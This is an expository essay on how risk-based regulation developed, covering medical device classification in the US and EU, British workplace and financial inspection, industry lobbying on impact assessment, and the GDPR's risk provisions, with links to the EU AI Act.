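*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) measured how far this had gone for meshes that surgeons use to support weak tissue, for instance after a hernia. Zargar and Carr looked up the predicates cited for the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on. They found 771 claims of equivalence, resting on 400 earlier devices. Of those 400, 97 per cent descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. Makers had since recalled three of the 400 for flaws in design or materials that caused serious injuries, and 12 of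 the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry (16 per cent) descended from at least one of the three. A mesh descended from a faulty one does not necessarily have the same fault, and Zargar and Carr say they could not measure how often it does.

Intended use can also change from one predicate to the next. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, makers of pelvic floor mesh cited the ProteGen sling as a predicate, and the sling's own predicate was a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvis. After years of complaints from injured women, the FDA moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse to Class III in 2016.

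In 1990 Congress defined substantial equivalence, let makers cite devices from after 1976 for comparison, and allowed the FDA to use guidelines and patient registries as well as formal standards for Class II devices. In 1997 it exempted most Class I devices from notification. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that a 510(k) clearance was not a finding that a device is safe or effective. It recommended replacing the route for Class II devices, but the FDA kept it. The Institute also saw no public-health crisis, since doctors' long use of the older devices gave some assurance about them.

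### Short laws and hired inspectors

European medical device law began largely as trade policy. In the 1980s member states had very different rules, and between 1988 and 1990 the European Commission learned of 25 more sets of rules in draft. Manufacturers wanted one set for the whole market. Pacemaker makers had formed a trade association in 1978, after the American company Medtronic recalled a faulty model and found that several European health ministries did not know what a recall was. The association's representatives later went to Brussels, and one of them told Fraser and colleagues that they ended up explaining the American device law to Commission officials.

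The Commission already had a method, known as the New Approach. Governments had struggled for years to agree on detailed technical rules for one product after another, so they adopted this quicker method in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). As CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains, European laws made this way contain only essential requirements, mostly about safety. Private standards bodies such as CEN write the technical details in harmonised standards. For example, the law might say that a pacemaker must not give its wearer electric shocks, and the standard would give the permitted leakage current in microamps. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but those who do are presumed to have met the law.

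For riskier products, an outside organisation also has to check the maker's work. Governments choose these organisations and notify the Commission of their names, so they are called notified bodies. Most are private companies, and the maker hires and pays one. With its certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state. Some notified bodies are older than any device law. Germany's TÜV companies, for example, grew out of associations that inspected steam boilers and whose members were exempt from state inspection. Notified bodies have a reason not to withdraw certificates, because they may lose the customer to a competitor.

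Germany's representative argued that devices, like medicines, should need clinical evidence that they work. Other negotiators thought the agency this would require was too expensive and that member states had too few experts to staff it. A directive on pacemakers and other powered implants followed in 1990, and the Medical Devices Directive of 1993 covered most other devices.

The 1993 directive had four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The FDA decides which class each type of device belongs to, but under the European directive makers classified their own products using 18 general rules. The essential requirements were the same for every class. The class mainly determined how much of the maker's work somebody else checked.

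### Classifying a wheelchair and a hip

Under the directive, a company that made hand-pushed wheelchairs and artificial hips in the late 1990s had to consider what each product was for, whether it entered the body and for how long, what it touched, and whether it needed power.

The wheelchair stays outside the body and has no motor. Rule 1 puts such devices in Class I unless another rule applies, and none does. The company writes its technical file, signs a declaration that the chair meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark, all without needing anyone outside the company to examine the chair.

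An artificial hip is implanted by surgery and stays in the body for more than 30 days, so Rule 8 puts it in Class IIb. The same rule puts an implant in Class III if, for example, it touches the heart or the central nervous system, or if the body absorbs it. A heart valve would therefore be in Class III, but a hip meets none of these conditions. A notified body has to audit the hip manufacturer's quality system, but it does not have to examine the design of each model, as it would for a Class III device.

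The rules use a device's contact with the body, and how long that contact lasts, as a proxy for danger. They put hip replacements in a class that turned out to be too low. In 2005, after requests from France and the United Kingdom, the Commission moved hip, knee and shoulder replacements to Class III. The FDA's list treated the wheelchair the same way but distinguished between types of hip replacement. Most with a metal ball in a plastic socket were in Class II, while those with a metal ball in a metal socket were in Class III.

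The EU had meanwhile passed New Approach laws for toys, lifts, machinery and much else, with definitions that did not quite match. In 2008 Parliament and the Council adopted Decision No 768/2008/EC, a template for future product laws that puts no duties on companies itself. It contains standard definitions of manufacturer, importer and distributor, criteria for notified bodies, and a menu of conformity assessments lettered A to H. Under module A, the maker does all the checking, while under module H, a notified body approves and monitors the maker's whole quality system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that much of the wording of the Commission's first draft of the AI Act came from the Decision.

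### Two failures in the top class

In the United States, the FDA had correctly put the metal-on-metal hips that caused the trouble in Class III, but it had not called for approval applications, so manufacturers could still use the temporary route from 1976. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used it for its ASR XL hip. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, counted 95 devices in that hip's ancestry. The metal surfaces in these hips rub together and shed particles, which can damage the surrounding tissue and loosen the implant. According to *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a summary from Redberg's university, UCSF, the rate of repeat surgery is often at least four times that for traditional hips.

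The first warning came from Australia's national joint registry, which records how implants perform after surgery. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, when about 93,000 people had them. By January 2013 the company faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Congress had told the FDA in 1990 to finish moving Class III devices to premarket approval, but it still had not finished in December 2012, RAPS reported. The FDA required that approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

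The worst case in Europe was a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women received PIP implants, and a British government review found that they ruptured about twice as often as other brands. Breast implants had been in Class III since 2003, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system. But inspectors came rarely and gave notice, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before they arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1993 directive had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the products, unless they had evidence of a problem.

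Both products were already in the highest class, so a stricter classification could not have prevented either failure. Even premarket approval can't catch every fault, because some appear only after thousands of patients have used a device for years. RAPS describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* which found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a ten-year period later had serious recalls.

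The EU replaced its directives with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits. For some high-risk devices, panels of independent experts review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. Fraser and colleagues call this a compromise to avoid creating a drug-style agency. Makers must collect data on their devices after sale and report serious incidents.

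The new system soon ran short of inspectors. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the EU extended the transition periods several times because notified bodies could not keep up, and some older devices now have until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The regulation also required all standards to go through harmonisation again, and the number of harmonised standards fell from about 220 under the directives to about 20 in January 2025. For most subjects, makers could no longer use a harmonised standard to show compliance, a convenience on which the New Approach depended.

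In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that some devices, including reusable surgical instruments and some software, would move to lower classes, and that many of them would no longer need a notified body. The trade publication Medical Device Network notes that the proposal would also take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category, leaving device law to cover the AI inside them. The proposal was before the European Parliament in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

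### When the device is software

Rules about contact with the body do not work well for software, which has no such contact. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the American, European and Japanese authorities, published a scheme for software that has a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The scheme classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the patient's care, with Category IV the highest.

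| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

For example, a program might analyse brain scans from patients who may be having a stroke, which is a critical condition. If doctors start treatment based on its diagnosis, it is in Category IV. If it only moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, it drives care and is in Category III. If it gathers the patient's earlier scans for the radiologist to consult, it informs care and is in Category II.

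The scheme sorts programs by severity rather than by risk as usually defined, because it does not consider how often the software is wrong. It also relies on the maker's description of the software's role, which may not match how the software is used. For example, if a tired radiologist simply accepts the order of the queue, software described as only sorting scans is deciding who gets treated first. The scheme is not binding, although European officials have used it to interpret their own law.

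The 2017 regulation is stricter in some respects. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. Much of this software had been in Class I, where makers certify their own products. The rule gives less weight than the 2014 scheme to how much a doctor relies on the program, which is one reason makers disliked it and the 2025 proposal would loosen it.

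Nearly all medical devices with AI in the United States have come through the 510(k) pathway, and many had little or no clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. A hospital may therefore be using an AI tool whose makers have shown only that it resembles an earlier device.

### What the AI Act took over

The drafters of the AI Act took five main parts from device law and the 2008 template:

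- Intended purpose, which largely decides an AI system's tier.
- Classes with different duties, although an AI system that no rule mentions falls into the lowest tier, whereas a new kind of American device starts in the highest.
- Conformity assessment before sale, which providers of most high-risk AI systems outside existing product laws can carry out themselves.
- Harmonised standards, which again give a presumption that the provider has met the law.
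- Monitoring after sale, including a duty to report serious incidents.

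## Why did regulators start to ration their own attention by risk?

Sorting products into classes determines what their makers have to do. A regulator also has to decide where to send its own staff, because they can't look at everything. In Britain, "risk-based regulation" has mostly meant deciding where to send staff. The idea developed in factory inspection, which had never had enough inspectors.

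### From a rota to a score

British factory inspectors used to visit factories on a fixed rota. In interviews reported in *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018), a retired chief inspector recalled that every factory was due a visit every four years, whether it was a Ford plant with thousands of workers or a small furniture workshop in the East End of London.

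In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a committee on safety at work. The committee reported in 1972 that nine groups of acts and some 500 regulations still left about 5 million employees without protection. Its members thought so much law encouraged employers to treat safety as the government's business, and they wanted employers and workers to regulate themselves. Inspectors' routine visits were often brief and unproductive, so the committee wanted them to concentrate on serious problems identified from data.

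The committee reached this view partly because of whom it listened to. *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001* (Sirrs, 2016) uses the committee's papers to show that its sponsor, the employment department, had been preparing similar legislation since 1967. The chief inspector of factories told members that more prosecutions would do harm, and they accepted this without testing it. The Trades Union Congress asked for more inspectors and bigger fines but got neither.

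The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which dropped the four-year rota in 1977. Its inspectors came to use a computerised rating instead. They gave each factory marks from 1 to 5 for its standards of health, safety and welfare. They also marked how many people the worst accident there would kill, and how far they trusted the managers to keep standards up. Multiplying the marks gave a rating between 1 and 100. Officials added up the ratings for the whole country, divided the total by the number of half-days their inspectors had, and aimed to visit the factories that scored above the result, which was 42 at first.

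That last step made the cut-off depend on the budget. Suppose the ratings add up to 4.2 million and inspectors have 100,000 half-days, which gives a cut-off of 42. If the Treasury cuts the number of inspectors by a third, the cut-off rises to 63, and a factory rated 50 drops off the list even though it is no safer. Inspectors made 481,000 inspections in 1975 and 246,000 in 1985. In 2013–14 HSE inspected 23,470 premises. Britain lost much of its heavy industry over those years, so some of the fall would have made sense under any system.

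### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE also had to decide how much risk to tolerate. In the mid-1980s the planning lawyer Sir Frank Layfield spent 340 days hearing evidence about a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. He concluded that the public had too little information to judge how nuclear safety was regulated, and asked HSE to publish guidelines on the risks it considered tolerable.

HSE did so in 1988, and its revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), separates two words that most writers on risk use interchangeably. People take an acceptable risk pretty well as it is. They live with a tolerable one for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. HSE sorted risks into three zones, with these approximate limits:

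| Zone | One person's yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

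HSE based its figures on risks that people already ran. One in 1,000 was about the yearly chance of dying at work in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, and one in a million was about the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. HSE's figures cover a single year, whereas the similar-looking American figures for benzene and beef covered a working life or a whole lifetime. Somebody who worked at HSE's upper limit for 45 years would have a more than 4 per cent chance of being killed by the work. That limit would be very lax on its own, so most of the protection has to come from the duty in the middle zone.

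Lawyers call that duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. In the passage that HSE quotes in its guidance, the judge weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the burden only slightly outweighs the risk.

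### What should a chemical plant spend?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a possible explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Engineers put its likelihood at one in 100,000 a year. Anyone certain to die in the explosion therefore faces a yearly risk in the middle zone, so the company has to ask what further precautions are reasonably practicable.

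The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance that it ever explodes is about one in 4,000. HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800, a permanent injury at £207,200, a serious one at £20,500 and a slight one at £300. The explosion would cost about £37.1 million in total, and a 4,000th of that is £9,283. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any safeguard that cost more. For an accident this bad, HSE would multiply the figure by up to ten, so the company might have to spend about £93,000 to remove the danger. It would have to buy a shutdown system that removed the danger for £60,000, but could refuse one that cost £200,000.

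The result depends heavily on the estimated one in 100,000 chance of an explosion, and HSE warns that such inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely, the limit would be nearly £280,000 and the company would have to buy the £200,000 system. The multiplier of ten is also a judgement, since HSE says only that it should grow with the risk. HSE also does not let companies use such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify a risk in the top zone.

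The test favours safety more than the American asbestos ruling did, because a company must pay for a safety measure unless the cost far exceeds the benefit. But the company usually does the first calculation, and an inspector has to visit to question it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still bases its decisions on tolerability.

### Hampton and the pet cemetery

In 2004 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked the businessman Philip Hampton how regulators could inspect more efficiently without lowering standards. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year. Auditors had found some that were hard to explain, such as the Environment Agency's eight visits a year to a pet cemetery. Trading standards officers, who check things like shop scales, had reached only 60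 per cent of their high-risk premises while making more than 70,000 visits to low-risk ones.

Hampton cited the Environment Agency's newer method as good practice, and most schemes of this kind follow similar steps. The regulator names the harm it wants to prevent, such as pollution of a river. It decides how much of that harm to accept, since preventing all of it would take an inspector at every site. It then scores each site. The Agency based its scores on the type of activity, the location, the permitted discharges and the quality of the management, and was about to add the site's compliance record. Officials use the score to decide how often to visit and, in the Agency's case, how much to charge, so a well-run site gets fewer visits and pays less.

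As safeguards, Hampton said regulators should open their scoring methods to scrutiny and always make a few inspections at random, partly to test whether the scores are right. He also wanted heavier penalties. In one case, a court fined a man £30,000 for dumping toxic waste that he had been paid £60,000 to dump. Incinerating the waste after it was recovered cost £167,000.

One of Hampton's examples shows how inspections can become more productive while finding fewer faults. In 2002–03 officers checked 370,000 alcohol measures and found 2 per cent inaccurate. They checked only 18,600 traders' weights, of which 6 per cent were inaccurate. Hampton pointed out that by checking a smaller share of the measures and twice as many weights, they could have made a quarter of a million fewer inspections. At the same error rates, though, they would have found about 3,900 faults instead of 8,500. Hampton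 noted that most alcohol measures are designed to err in the customer's favour. That is a good reason to worry less about them, but it is a judgement about which faults matter, which can't be made from error rates alone.

Hampton estimated that regulators could do without up to a third of their inspections. The government accepted all 35 of his recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*. Almond and Esbester report that HSE, which Hampton had praised for targeting its visits well, halved its inspection rate between 2004 and 2007. Local authorities' health and safety inspections fell by 95 per cent after 2009–10, during years of deep spending cuts.

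In 2011 ministers took whole sectors off HSE's list for routine visits, including farming, quarries and health care. Some of these had among the highest rates of work-related injury and illness in the country. The government said inspection was unlikely to be effective there. An HSE official explained that farms are scattered, and that nobody can reach 40 per cent of the industry by meeting the 20 biggest farmers. This may be a sensible way to use a small staff, but it means a "risk-based" list can leave out some of the most dangerous workplaces.

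### Scoring the banks

Banking was the hardest test of risk-based regulation. Parliament had given the Financial Services Authority (FSA) responsibility for banks, insurers, mortgage brokers and many other firms. The FSA scored each firm on how much damage its failure would do (impact), which depended largely on its size. It also scored how likely the firm was to get into trouble (probability), which supervisors judged from its business and controls. Together, the scores determined how closely the FSA watched the firm. Officials said openly that they did not aim to prevent every failure.

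Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England, was big enough to count as high-impact. It had grown quickly by borrowing from investors in the money markets, and relied much less on savers' deposits than most lenders. In early 2006 its supervisors gave it no programme of problems to fix and scheduled the next full assessment for three years later. In August 2007 the money markets seized up. In September customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

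The FSA's internal auditors published their review in March 2008. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, that senior officials had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank and had not made proper use of the information it held. They could not confirm that staff had applied the scoring system properly. By this account, the fault lay mostly in how people used the system.

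In 2009 the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and given too little attention to the financial system as a whole. They had also checked procedures without asking whether the banks' strategies made sense. Scoring each bank separately could not show that many banks depended on the same markets and would lose access to them at the same time. The FSA's 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government had rescued in 2008, found that the FSA had assigned too few supervisors to the bank and given too little attention to its capital and ready cash. It also blamed sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch". The FSA had already put the bank in its top category for the damage its failure would do. As with the French breast implants, this did little good because the inspectors were looking at the wrong things.

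### What the scores leave out

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, of the London School of Economics, have studied such schemes in several countries. Their main criticism is that a scoring system tends to find the risks its designers already know about and miss new ones. Small risks can add up across thousands of firms that never score highly enough to be inspected. Scores may also be a poor guide to how a firm will react to inspection, which matters because some managers need only advice and others will ignore anything short of a court order.

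They also deny that the scores are neutral. Almond and Esbester quote their view that scoring involves "a complex set of choices" about which risks deserve attention, how to measure them and how much failure to allow. HSE faced this problem in the 2000s with Fit3, a programme that directed inspectors to frequent but mostly less serious harms such as slips and trips. That was a reasonable reading of "risk", and it was the problem of the vegetable slicer and the heater on a national scale. Inspectors disliked having to ignore things that looked wrong but were not on the list. The injury figures hardly changed, and HSE dropped the programme.

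Henry Rothstein of King's College London and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of why regulators favor risk-based methods. A regulator faces the danger that a factory will explode and the danger that people will blame the regulator for the explosion. An official who has published a scoring method and a tolerated level of failure can answer that the accident fell within that level. By this account, the more governments ask regulators to justify themselves, the more regulators will describe their work in terms of risk.

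The theory is difficult to test, because an official who wants to save lives and one who wants to avoid blame may well set the same priorities. HSE's history supports it in part. Sirrs calls the tolerability scheme "a safety control against reputational risk, criticism and budgetary attack". But the scheme began as Layfield's attempt to tell the public more, and it also gave common terms to HSE, which had absorbed several older inspectorates with different standards. The scheme gave HSE little protection. Once HSE had set out its reasoning, firms found it easier to challenge, and the agency came under heavier political attack in the following years.

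### Risk assessment before the law exists

By the time Hampton reported, the European Union was already using risk to choose which farm-subsidy claims and food businesses to inspect. Its "Better Regulation" programme applied risk at an earlier stage, when officials decide whether to propose a law. Since 2002 the European Commission has written impact assessments that are meant to weigh a proposal's economic, environmental and social effects. These assessments are closer to the American cost-benefit tradition than to Robens or Hampton, although British governments promoted both approaches.

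So did British American Tobacco (BAT). Court cases in the United States had forced tobacco companies to publish their internal files, and for *Working the System*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) searched those files for evidence of lobbying on European lawmaking. They reviewed just under 6,800 documents, judged 714 relevant, and interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former Commission staff.

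The files show that from 1995 BAT's managers thought a duty to carry out formal risk assessments could help them block restrictions on smoking in public places and on tobacco advertising. Consultants advised the company to work through a "front" organisation and recruit other big firms. BAT went to the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, which set up a forum on risk assessment. The forum's members and participants included chemical, drug and food companies. During the treaty negotiations of 1996–97, the forum and its allies lobbied governments, concentrating on Britain, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

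The British delegation proposed a protocol that was added to the Treaty of Amsterdam. It directed the Commission to consult widely before proposing laws and to keep the burdens on businesses and others as small as the aim allowed. In an internal document, BAT called this "an important victory". However, the protocol did not mention risk assessment, and BAT's staff had to hope that officials would interpret it as BAT wanted. In 1998 they helped organise a conference on the subject, which the British government sponsored during its presidency of the EU, and BAT's role in it was largely hidden.

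Companies later made use of the procedures. While the EU was drafting REACH, its chemicals law, the Commission's research department hired a consultancy already working for the German chemical industry. The firm's cost estimate was at least 300 times the Commission's lowest. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) found that the impact assessment for that directive finished about 18 months late, after the tobacco industry had attacked a study behind it and helped generate many of the 85,000 responses to a public consultation. Along the way the Commission dropped plain packaging and a ban on shop displays. The directive still passed, with larger health warnings and a ban on most flavoured cigarettes. The two studies share an author, Anna Gilmore, but the second relies mainly on different evidence, including 581 documents released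 under freedom of information rules.

Smith and colleagues conclude that BAT and its allies "fundamentally altered" how the EU makes policy. Their evidence is strong on what BAT wanted and did, but weaker on how much difference it made. The Commission had used a limited form of business impact assessment since 1986, and the European employers' federation already favoured cost-benefit analysis in 1995, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Managers who report a victory to their colleagues also have a reason to exaggerate their part in it. The Commission staff interviewed for the study knew nothing of the tobacco industry's involvement, which could mean that the campaign was well hidden or that it mattered less than BAT believed.

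One company's files also can't establish why other people favoured risk assessment. Some of BAT's allies probably wanted similar protection for their own products, but the study drew on few of their internal papers. HSE was already using risk to choose which factories to visit in 1977, long before BAT took an interest. The files also provide no evidence about who later lobbied for a risk-based AI law.

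## How did risk enter data protection law?

Chemical, factory and device laws mainly protect people from injury and illness, while data protection law gives them rights over information about themselves. A customer can ask a shop what information it holds about her, have mistakes corrected and often have the record deleted, without showing that the shop has harmed her or is likely to. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the protection of personal data as a separate right. Yet the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, ties many of a company's duties to risk. Its method draws most on enterprise risk management and environmental impact assessment, since the company studies the dangers of its own plans before carrying them out.

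### Prior checking

The GDPR's predecessor, the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), already contained some risk-based rules. Organisations generally had to notify a national data protection authority before they processed personal data by computer. Processing means doing almost anything with the data, including storing it. Governments could waive this requirement where the processing was unlikely to affect people's rights, and organisations had to match their security to the risks.

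Article 20 required each government to identify operations "likely to present specific risks" to people's rights and freedoms. The authority or an independent data protection official had to examine these operations before they began, a procedure known as prior checking. According to the preamble, very few operations would present such risks. It gave the example of processing that shuts somebody out of a benefit or a contract. Prior checking worked like a licence in countries where the authority could refuse permission, while elsewhere the authority only gave an opinion.

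### The drafting fight

The European Commission based its 2012 proposal for the GDPR on the right to data protection in the EU treaties. The proposal dropped the general duty to notify authorities and gave companies a long list of other duties. For example, every company with 250 employees or more would have needed a data protection officer, regardless of its business.

BUSINESSEUROPE (2013), the European employers' federation, complained that the draft often imposed the same duties regardless of how a company used personal data. DIGITALEUROPE (2013), which represents technology companies, wanted duties to depend on factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of people involved. It argued that companies would work harder to reduce risk if they earned lighter duties by doing so, and that companies were best placed to judge the risks. DIGITALEUROPE sent its paper to a Dutch official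 in December 2013.

Many governments already supported a risk-based approach. In December 2012 ministers told their negotiators to strengthen it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a progress report by the Irish government, which was chairing the talks. In March 2013 most ministers wanted data protection officers to be optional, as Agence Europe's *Member states cover their backs on data protection* (2013) reported. In June the Irish justice minister announced consensus on the risk-based approach, according to SCL's *Irish Presidency Proposes Risk-Based Adjustments to Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation* (2013).

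The data protection authorities had no objection to a risk-based approach. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Peter Hustinx, had recommended it as a way to make the law less prescriptive. Britain's Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, worried that rigid rules would stop his office from choosing its cases by risk. Hampton had raised the same concern about inspectors. But the authorities were alarmed by the suggestion that low-risk processing might escape the basic rules.

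Europe's data protection authorities replied in May 2014 through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. In its *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection*, they complained that people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting risk as an alternative to established rights. The authorities held that people's rights and the basic principles of data protection apply at any level of risk. A company must always have a lawful reason to use data, for instance, and must collect no more than it needs. Only compliance measures, such as record-keeping and impact assessments, could vary with risk. A village choir and a health insurer would both have to show a member her file, but only the insurer would need a formal impact assessment.

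The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) had begun a project on privacy risk a few months earlier. CIPL is a think tank funded by more than 85 member companies and subsidised by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Its paper *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014) also denied that risk should dilute people's rights. It proposed a grid with threats, such as stolen data, along one side and harms, such as lost earnings or embarrassment, along the other. A company would score each combination for likelihood and seriousness. The company would then decide how high a score counted as significant, subject to any guidance from its regulator.

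The two papers disagreed about how to treat benefits. Suppose a phone company wants to sell location data to traffic planners. CIPL's *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) calls risk management "fundamentally a balancing test", so shorter commutes would be weighed against the risk that someone uses the data to find a former partner. The Article 29 Working Party said the company's interests were irrelevant to measuring the risk and belonged to the separate question of whether it could lawfully use the data. The GDPR follows the Working Party here, because it requires an impact assessment to cover necessity and proportionality separately from the risks to people.

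CIPL had good access to regulators. More than 50 privacy experts, industry representatives and regulators attended its Paris workshop in March 2014, and it ran another in 2016 with the Dutch justice ministry (CIPL, 2016). It sent Richard Thomas, a former British Information Commissioner, to an OECD meeting to calm civil society groups who feared for people's rights (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2014). But CIPL can't have started the turn to risk, since ministers had ordered it more than a year before CIPL's project began. CIPL probably had more influence on accountability, the older idea that a company must be able to demonstrate its compliance. DIGITALEUROPE was already citing CIPL's work on accountability in 2013.

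### What the negotiators settled on

In August 2014 the Council of the European Union (2014) was working with three levels of risk: any risk, high risk and very high risk. Some governments wanted definitions, while Ireland and the Commission warned that a list of risks would not last. The Dutch proposed that a company facing a very high risk should need the authority's permission to proceed, but most governments opposed making companies wait even for an opinion.

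The final law, which the EU adopted in 2016, distinguishes only "risk" and "high risk". Article 24 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to take measures suited to the likelihood and severity of the risks, and to be able to show that it complies. Article 25 applies the same idea to design. A weather app might ask for the user's town rather than their exact location. Article 32 covers security, so the choir may need only a password on its membership list, while a hospital will need encryption and a log of who opens each file.

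Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours to report a data breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A choir whose encrypted laptop is stolen probably has nothing to report, but a hospital that emails HIV results to the wrong list must tell both the authority and the patients. The final law adopted the governments' "high risk" wording for notices to individuals, which Bitkom (2015), the German digital industry association, had backed. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted controllers to report only serious breaches to the authority, but the law set a lower threshold. In November 2025, the Commission proposed limiting those reports to high-risk breaches.

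The requirement to appoint a data protection officer also came to depend on risk. The 250-employee threshold disappeared, and a private company needs an officer mainly if its core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

### Cameras in the cab

Article 35 contains the GDPR's most elaborate risk procedure, the data protection impact assessment, which a controller must carry out before any processing likely to result in a high risk. Three cases always require an assessment: automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For other cases, data protection authorities published guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria, and processing that meets two of them normally requires an assessment.

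Suppose a bus company with 400 drivers wants cameras in its cabs that detect drowsiness and send each driver's score to the depot.

| Criterion | Does the bus company's plan meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes, every driver gets a score |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | Only if the software itself takes drivers off shifts |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes, throughout every shift |
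| Sensitive or highly personal data | Probably, since drooping eyelids can point to a sleep disorder |
| Large scale | Arguable with 400 people |
| Combining datasets | Only if managers compare scores with sick leave |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, because employees can't easily refuse their employer |
| New technology | Yes |
| Keeping people from a right, service or contract | Possibly, if drivers who refuse lose their jobs |

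With at least four clear matches, the company needs an assessment. The company first describes the plan and its purpose, then asks whether the cameras are necessary and proportionate. Since the aim is to keep drivers awake, an alarm in the cab might achieve that without sending anything to the depot.

The company then considers what could go wrong for the drivers. If each driver works 220 shifts a year, they work 88,000 in total, and one false alarm in every 500 shifts would mean 176 false alarms a year. A typical driver would have a false report of drowsiness put on file about once every two years, and a few of those reports might lead to a suspension. Finally, the company sets out its safeguards. If the alarm sounds only in the cab and the system deletes the pictures within seconds, a false alarm only briefly irritates the driver.

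If the company insists on keeping scores for disciplinary use and can't reduce the risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the authority. If the authority thinks the plan is unlawful, it has eight weeks to advise the company in writing, or up to 14 in a complicated case, and it can ban the processing. This consultation is what remains of prior checking, the 1995 system in which the authority judged risky cases first. The company now makes that first judgment, and the authority hears of the plan only if the company concludes that its own safeguards are not enough.

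### Can a right be more or less at risk?

The GDPR mentions risk so often that Efroni, Mischau and colleagues (2019) compiled a table of the passages in *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR*. But Böröcz (2016) points out in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* that the law does not explain what a risk to a right is or how to assess it. Chemical risk assessors count cancer cases, but it is less clear what a data protection officer should count.

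The legal scholar Claudia Quelle doubts that the authorities can keep rights fixed while duties vary, and subtitled one article "we can't have our cake and eat it, too". Article 24 covers compliance with the whole regulation, so a company with low-risk processing may do less to make sure it respects people's rights. The choir and the insurer must both give a member her file if she asks, but the choir may rely on a volunteer who sometimes forgets to send it. Quelle also sees a benefit if companies want to comply well. According to Dunn and De Gregorio's *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, she describes a "compliance 2.0" in which companies fit their safeguards to the situation instead of ticking boxes.

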